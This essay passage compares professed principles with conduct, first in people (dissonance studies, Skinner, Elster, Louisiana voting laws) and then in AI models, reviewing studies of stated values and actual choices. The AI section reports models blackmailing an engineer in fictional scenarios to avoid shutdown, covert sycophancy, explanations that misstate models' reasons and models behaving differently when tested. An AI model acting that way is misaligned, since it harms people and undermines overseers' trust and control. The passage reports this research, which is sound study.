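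People can relieve the discomfort without acting on the principle. In a 1997 follow-up, Stone and colleagues let some students who had been through the condom procedure donate to a homeless shelter but not buy condoms. Most of them donated. When other students could do either, most bought condoms. People apparently prefer to repair the fault itself but will accept a different good deed as a substitute. Ferguson (2024) pools research on how one moral act influences the next, and discusses such compensation along with consistency and "licensing", in which a good deed makes people feel free to behave worse. After an uncomfortable talk with a colleague about her nephew, Inge might keep the nephew and give money to a scholarship fund.

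### What an insincere speaker cannot do

Arguments and embarrassment can only work on someone who cares at least slightly about the principle or about being consistent. The historian Quentin Skinner argued that principles also constrain people who care about neither.

In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2012) argues against Sir Lewis Namier, the leading historian of eighteenth-century British politics, who dismissed politicians' professed ideals as "flapdoodle". On Skinner's reading, Namier claims first that politicians invoke ideals to make their conduct look moral when it is not. He then concludes that these ideals play no part in causing what politicians do, so historians can leave them out of the explanation. Skinner is willing to grant the first claim but denies that the second follows from it.

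Skinner's example was Viscount Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to the Whig prime minister Sir Robert Walpole in the 1720s and 1730s. Organised opposition to the king's ministers still looked close to sedition. Goldie explains in *The context of The Foundations* that Bolingbroke made his campaign respectable by appealing to traditional Whig ideals, although he was a Tory and had once served the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. Skinner did not think historians could establish whether Bolingbroke was sincere. But having chosen this defence, Bolingbroke had to make complaints that suited it. According to The New York Review of Books, he had to attack Walpole's corruption and reliance on a standing army, because political theorists of the day regarded these as the tools absolute rulers used to crush liberty. Namier's followers dismissed such professed principles as "flapdoodle" and had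 never asked why Bolingbroke chose these ones over others.

Skinner generalised the point in *The Foundations of Modern Political Thought* (1978), arguing that anyone who wants to be seen as a man of honour can act only in certain ways. He can choose flattering words for what he already plans, but he also has "the problem of tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language". In an interview, Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki's *On Encountering the Past*, Skinner concluded that moral vocabularies limit what people can make legitimate and therefore what they can do.

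Suppose that Inge wants to hire her nephew. She cares nothing for equal opportunity but wants a reputation for fairness, so she has to advertise the job, interview other candidates and be able to explain why she chose him. She can still hire him if he is only slightly weaker than the best candidate. But if the job is for an accountant and he has no bookkeeping experience, she will have to hire someone else. The principle has then changed whom she hires, so strictly speaking it is more than verbal cover, even though she does not accept it herself. It constrains her because other people accept it, or because she thinks they do.

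Bolingbroke's case is weaker evidence that professed principles constrain conduct than Skinner's argument needs. It shows that Whig ideals shaped what Bolingbroke said against Walpole, but they did not stop him from trying to bring Walpole down. A better example would be a politician who gave up a plan because no respectable description would fit it, but such plans seldom leave records. Skilled speakers can also stretch the meaning of moral words. Goldie reports that Skinner once planned to study how merchants came to apply religious words to business, so that "provident", a word connected with God's providence, became praise for traders. In *Visions of Politics*, Skinner accordingly treats language as a resource as well as a constraint.

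### The civilising force of hypocrisy

Someone addressing a public assembly can hardly say "vote for this because it will make me richer", so he looks for an argument based on the common good that leads to the same result. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster called the effect of this pressure "the civilising force of hypocrisy".

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, gives two reasons why a speaker cannot simply present his original demand as a principle. He has to be consistent, because he will look like an opportunist if he appeals to a principle when it helps him and drops it when it hurts him. He also has to avoid an argument that fits his interests too perfectly, since listeners would see through it. Suppose rich delegates want only the rich to vote. They might propose a literacy requirement, knowing that most of the poor cannot read. But some poor men can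 read and some rich men cannot, so the delegates get somewhat less than they wanted, and they may get very little of it if a later government builds schools.

Professing a principle might also have a longer-term effect, which would be more surprising. Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) considers the idea that people who must keep talking about the common good will end up caring about it, because it is hard to keep defending a view without coming to hold some of it. Elster was sceptical of relying on this, but the lasting shift that Strandberg found in people who had argued for falsified answers gives the idea some support.

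Publicity has drawbacks too. Elster (2012), in *Deliberation and Constitution Making*, compares assemblies that write constitutions. The Americans met in private in Philadelphia in 1787, while the French assembly of 1789 debated in front of noisy galleries. Speakers with an audience have more reason to sound impartial, but they also seek its approval and find it harder to admit that an opponent has persuaded them. James Madison reportedly said many years later that the Philadelphia convention would never have agreed on a constitution if it had met in public.

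The audience may not want impartiality, either. When the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared business lobbyists' confidential letters to officials with letters the public could read, he found little sign that publicity made the lobbyists less selfish. Lobbyists who write in public also want to show the firms that pay them how hard they are fighting. Publicity didn't make Batson's participants fairer either, although it led more of them to flip the coin.

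### How Louisiana kept Black citizens from voting

After the Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. White politicians in the South who wanted to stop Black men from voting therefore had to find other grounds. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to be able to read and write or to own property. This would have excluded many poor white men, so the state exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could legally vote at the start of 1867, when hardly any Black men could. Black voter registration fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. White registration fell too, but by much less.

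Up to a point, the politicians behaved as Skinner and Elster would expect. They could not write "white men only", and the rule they adopted also shut out some white men, but they still got nearly everything they wanted. The rule was compatible with the American Creed because, as Merton points out, the creed does not include the claim that individuals are equally able. A reading test supposedly judges individuals, and a registrar who gives a hard passage to a Black farmer and an easy one to his white neighbour can say that he has applied the same rule to both.

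Some politicians were open about their intent to discriminate. At Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901–02, the delegate Carter Glass announced that he meant to discriminate "to the very extremity of permissible action" under the federal Constitution. He did not need to pretend otherwise because the white audience that mattered to him shared his aim, and the Black citizens who did not share it were about to lose their votes. He worried only about the courts. A professed principle constrains an insincere person if someone who takes it seriously can make trouble for that person. This supports Ellison's complaint that Myrdal left out power.

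The words of the Fifteenth Amendment eventually mattered. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather exemption in 1915, and in 1965 Congress suspended literacy tests in much of the South after years of protest by Black Americans. Protesters had the advantage of demanding that the country keep a promise it had already made. But the promise by itself had protected very few Black voters in the South for most of a century.

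### How long the effects last

Most of the psychological experiments followed people for minutes or hours. The meat study is an exception. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that the students' meat purchases showed no sign of recovering during the two months of available data. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed students for longer after a single talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of meals with meat was roughly five or six percentage points lower among students who heard the talk than in a control group, and the difference was still there three years later. Because the talk gave self-interested reasons as well as moral ones, the study is clearer evidence that one lesson can have a lasting effect on habits than that a moral principle can.

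Meals may suit this kind of change unusually well because a student chooses lunch every day, and a new verdict soon becomes routine. Inge fills three posts a year, and her nephew applies only once. By then she will have formed no routine, and she may have forgotten the lesson and the discomfort that came with it. If she adopted a rule while the lesson was fresh, such as letting a colleague choose whenever a relative applies, she would not need to remember the lesson later.

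Whole populations can also come to give a principle less weight. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* compares national surveys in which Americans ranked the same 18 values that Rokeach had given his students. Equality fell more than any other value over those years. Asking people only whether they accepted equality would have missed this change, because they still accepted it but had come to rank other values above it.

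## Do the stated values of AI systems match their choices?

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. Researchers can train one copy of a model on a principle and another copy without it, then compare what the two copies choose. This is close to raising Inge a second time without the principle of equal opportunity and seeing whom she hires, which nobody can do. Language models also state principles as readily as people do. If Inge's firm used one to shortlist applicants, the model would probably write a good paragraph on equal opportunity when she asked, and she would need to know whether the principle in that paragraph affected the shortlist.

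### The principles developers publish

AI companies write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and the company treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents that company's equivalent, the Model Spec, as a public framework for model behaviour.

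A published framework gives outsiders a definite standard for checking a model's conduct. But it describes what the developer wants, which may differ from both what the model says it values and what the model does. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

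In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. Anthropic also had an AI system judge answers against those principles, and used its judgments in further training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer variant. Each training example contains 8 to 15 principles, a draft answer, a check of the draft against the principles, and a decision to keep or revise it. Two-thirds of the examples end in a revision, to encourage the model to attempt revisions. A second phase then rewards better reasoning about the principles.

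The principles used to train AI systems can be very general. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts how the Constitutional AI team compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is "good for humanity". The model with the single principle behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. Detailed principles gave developers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. A model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training text, and developers may not discover its interpretation until after they release it. Similarly, people who agree on "equal opportunity" may not discover until later that they mean different things by it.

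Developers have recently put more weight on explaining reasons to AI systems. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one emphasises judgment about the situation. Anthropic expects that explaining its reasons will make training more likely to produce good values.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions do not cover every situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new structure is meant to explain why a model should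 follow the document, and that OpenAI is exploring training methods to help models understand the principles. In one of the document's examples, a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it should state that assumption so the user can correct it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that few people would dispute the five values in the new version, but that these values often conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had already studied such conflicts in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, using more than 300,000 queries that set published principles against each other. Models from four developers resolved the conflicts differently, and the researchers found thousands of cases where a specification was contradictory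 or unclear. A model that breaks one published principle may therefore be following another.

### Learning the words without the habit

A language model can learn to recite a principle from one kind of text and learn how to act from another. Training on articles about an AI system's values makes the model more likely to state those values fluently, while training on examples of how to allocate jobs makes it more likely to allocate them similarly. What the model learns from the articles may also affect how it allocates jobs, but training does not guarantee it.

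Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much carries over. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. Under its charter, each run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties and no regard to price. The rival policy is to pick the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Each set of documents contained 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

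Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 worked examples in which choosing by the charter and choosing by the lowest price led to the same crew. In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of these examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the policy the documents had not described. They then tested the models on cases where the two policies conflict.

| Documents describe | Worked examples | Choices that fit the documents |
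|---|---|---|
| The charter | All fit both policies | 90% |
| The charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both policies | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

In conversation, the model that followed the charter 13% of the time was hard to tell from the one that followed it 90% of the time. It recalled the clauses about as well and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit. But their choices differed again when the researchers raised the price of the crew the charter favoured. The model kept choosing that crew without the conflicting examples, but with them it switched to the cheaper crew more and more often as the price difference grew.

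The 164 examples, only 2% of the total, could have this effect because they were the only ones that showed what to do when the charter and the price conflict, and all of them favoured price. The other 98% fitted both policies. A new clerk who saw the boss take the cheap crew in every such conflict would probably draw the same conclusion, even if the staff handbook said otherwise.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing worked examples. The charter documents then affected the models' choices much less. When one of these models wrote out its reasoning first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheap crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or ignored them. They ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, so the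 exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, which recurred in models of different sizes.

### What carries over from people

Nobody knows whether language models have attitudes in Ross's sense, but we can study whether principles affect their choices without knowing this. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they can study preferences without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) apply Schwitzgebel's dispositional view of belief to models, regardless of their inner workings. On this approach, a principle is operative in a model if training on it changes the model's choices.

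Terms of blame apply less well to AI systems. Batson's definition of moral hypocrisy requires a wish to appear moral, and a mismatch between a model's words and its choices is not evidence of that wish. The charter-trained model that picks the cheap crew looks more like Mill's Christians, who professed their religion's maxims but followed custom, although the model learned its custom from 164 examples.

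It can also be unclear whose values a model is describing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and then asked about their values using both "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, even in Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models. A model can evidently learn facts about a character called Claude without giving them as its own answers when asked what it thinks. The nearest human parallel is Hare's "inverted commas" use of moral words.

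### Values in the abstract and in dilemmas

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared six models' statements about values with the actions they selected in particular countries and areas of life. It found substantial gaps, which varied with the value, the culture and the topic. In an example about health in Nigeria, a model disagreed with social power as a value but selected the action that expressed it. Some of these gaps may be reasonable, since a person can dislike power as an aim and still want a health minister to have enough of it to get vaccines delivered.

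Chiu and colleagues correlate a model's stated ranking of values with the ranking shown by its choices. They drew 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the stated ranking, they ask the model which value it puts first in every pair. For the ranking from choices, they use AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas developed from questions such as whether the model would lie to save a sick child.

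*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this procedure with 24 models and varied which answers they could give. When Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers excluded those answers from the calculation. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

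A change in the questionnaire thus made a model that had seemed to ignore its stated values appear largely to follow them. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and when models could give neutral answers, they did so for between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Forced answers to such questions may be close to random, which would lower the correlation. But leaving out the neutral answers also removes the values on which a model has no firm priority, so the figure of 0.7 describes only its clearest commitments. The results near zero do not prove that the stated values are insincere either, because so many answers were neutral that few definite choices were left to rank.

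Mahajan and colleagues then reminded each model of its values by including its stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. The reminder seldom helped, and it made the Claude models less consistent with their rankings. They report that in earlier research, a similar reminder improved the match by about 23% with three values but by only about 4% with six. A ranked list of 16 values may be hard to apply because two or three of them will bear on any given dilemma, and the list does not specify how to weigh a small breach of one against a large breach of another.

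### Choosing a task and doing it

Wang and colleagues object that many studies of "revealed" preferences never make a model act. They describe an experiment by Gu, Wang and Han, who asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told them to imagine that they controlled the trolley. Both times, the models only judged an imagined case. If Inge answered the same questions, we could compare her general view with her judgment of a specific case, but she could still act differently with a real applicant.

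In the experiments, 20 models from ten providers each chose between two tasks and then had to start the one it picked. Some choices were between a short and a long version of the same job, such as alphabetizing words or inventing metaphors. Others were between two questions from Quora or two pieces of office work.

The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that, given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one, the models would choose the other about six times in seven. They call this "covert sycophancy", by analogy with the better-known tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It is easy to miss because a model could avoid such questions when it has a choice and still honestly answer every question it gets.

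This avoidance does not strictly breach a principle of honesty, and a preference for questions the model can help with might explain part of it. The models also preferred questions in a distressed tone, so they were not just avoiding unhappy people. However, the researchers used models to label which questions had uncomfortable answers, and different models agreed only moderately on labels of this kind. A chatbot doesn't choose its questions in ordinary use, so the tendency would matter more if Inge's firm let a model decide which files to examine closely.

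AI models differ less in their stated values than in their behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that different models stated nearly identical values, far more alike than people's, but often did not behave accordingly. When every model professes the same values, as nearly every person professes to support equal opportunity, a buyer cannot use those statements to tell which model will behave better.

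In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models state more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues found the same with tasks that models had to perform. More capable models made fewer circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. Their choices are therefore better evidence of a disposition, but a consistent disposition can be unrelated to the values a model professes. The models' dislike of real-estate work, for instance, has no obvious source in their training or in any published principle.

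### Can a model say why it chose?

Freedman and Toni compared the reasons models gave with the pattern of their choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on everything. The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. On 100 new problems, these weights predicted the model's choice 80% of the time. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one indicated by the weights only 61% of the time.

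In most of these problems, the chosen option is better on only one or two attributes, so a model that named one of those attributes at random would match the weights about half the time. This is a rough calculation that assumes the researchers drew the ratings evenly. Even a perfectly accurate reporter would score only about 80%, because the model's reason can hardly agree with the weights when they predict the wrong choice. The average model did somewhat better than random naming and much worse than accurate reporting. Results ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies with extended reasoning.

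The models were selective about which attributes they named. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never cited it. They gave respectable reasons that fitted the choice, as people do when they justify a verdict after reaching it. This does not show that the explanations were rationalisations, because the model had to name its reason in the same short line as its choice, and the weights only estimate what influenced that choice.

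*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how training can shape the explanations models give for their choices. Its models learned from constitutions with numbered rules that led them to favour American products. Asked why they had picked an American company or cheese, some models cited the rule, some cited American jobs and industry, and some praised the taste of the cheese. The kind of explanation depended on the motivation the constitution gave for its rules. The difference may be only in wording. Asking the models about an American brand that makes its cheese abroad could test this, since concern for American jobs and obedience to a rule about American products might lead to different choices.

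Models can sometimes describe their own tendencies correctly. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices or of computer code with security flaws. The examples never described the behaviour in words. Models that had learned to take risks still described themselves as risk-seeking, and a model that had learned to write flawed code reported that its code was insecure. Training a model on examples of behaviour can therefore change how it describes itself. A broad tendency like this may be easier for a model to report than which of four attributes decided a single choice.

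### Do reasons teach better than examples?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the harmful action. The rate of misconduct in their tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

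They then generated new answers with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation as before, but now gave reasons. Training on the best of these sets of answers reduced misconduct to about 3%. This suggests that training on reasons works better than training on conduct alone, although the sets also differed in other ways. The instructions for the best set also told the assistant to be open about what it was doing, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so some of the improvement may have come from greater deference rather than a better understanding of why blackmail is wrong.

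In another set of examples, a user described an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. Misconduct was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and about 1% with it. Giving good advice seems to have improved this model's behavior more than it improved the behavior of the students who recorded speeches about safe sex.

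Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. They recognised that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. In their experiments, models that recalled its contents better also tended to behave better, which they took as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But this correlation does not show that knowing the principles produced the conduct, because models trained on more documents had more chances both to memorise the text and to pick up good conduct from it. Baines and colleagues found that knowing the principles and behaving well did not always go together.

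Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that its later training did not demonstrate. The charter documents covered seven clauses, and the worked examples illustrated five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy not trained on the documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with general descriptions. In an invented programming language, where every line ends in two semicolons, training on examples of some rules made models follow the remaining rules less often.

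These results are evidence against the idea that describing a principle is enough, but a ship charter is an unusually hard case. Someone who understands that the charter aims at fairness could guess that crews with few runs should come first, but not that a crew's rank in the registry settles the last tie. Moral principles may carry over to new cases more easily because the reasons for them make it clearer what they require.

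Training on conduct can also have wide effects. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations. These conversations made up a small share of the training, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, including tests of deception. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on other subjects. Nobody has directly compared this method with Anthropic's.

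The two companies' results also differ on how long the effect of principles lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in March 2026 that similar benefits tended to disappear once a model was trained in reasoning. The companies use different models and documents, which may explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues recommend teaching principles and examples together, and the charter experiments support this recommendation. The documents had a large effect when the worked examples allowed it, but a few contrary examples were enough to undo it.

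### Wording, stories and tests

All these findings depend on how researchers ask the questions. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the list, and they had to correct for this bias before they could estimate any preferences. Mahajan and colleagues cite other research in which forced choices changed with the framing of the question. Before attributing a value to a model, researchers should therefore check that the model still shows it when the wording and order change. People are sensitive to such changes too, as the philosophers who read two trolley cases in different orders showed, but a researcher can ask a model a hundred versions of the same question without it remembering the earlier ones.

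Invented dilemmas raise another problem, because a model may treat them as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters in such stories usually behave. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The AI's name should not matter to someone who thinks sabotage is wrong, just as the victim's name should not have mattered to the students who judged the trolley cases. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because if a model can send emails, the engineer receives the threat even if the model was only continuing a story.

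OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so test results can overstate or understate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

Inge could still test the model that shortlists her applicants. She could give it pairs of real applications that differ only in the surname, in the format her firm normally uses, and repeat each comparison with the order reversed. If her nephew's surname improves an application's chances, the model is not treating applicants equally, even if it writes well about equal opportunity. She should also check the past decisions her firm supplied as examples, because they may include her decision to hire her nephew.
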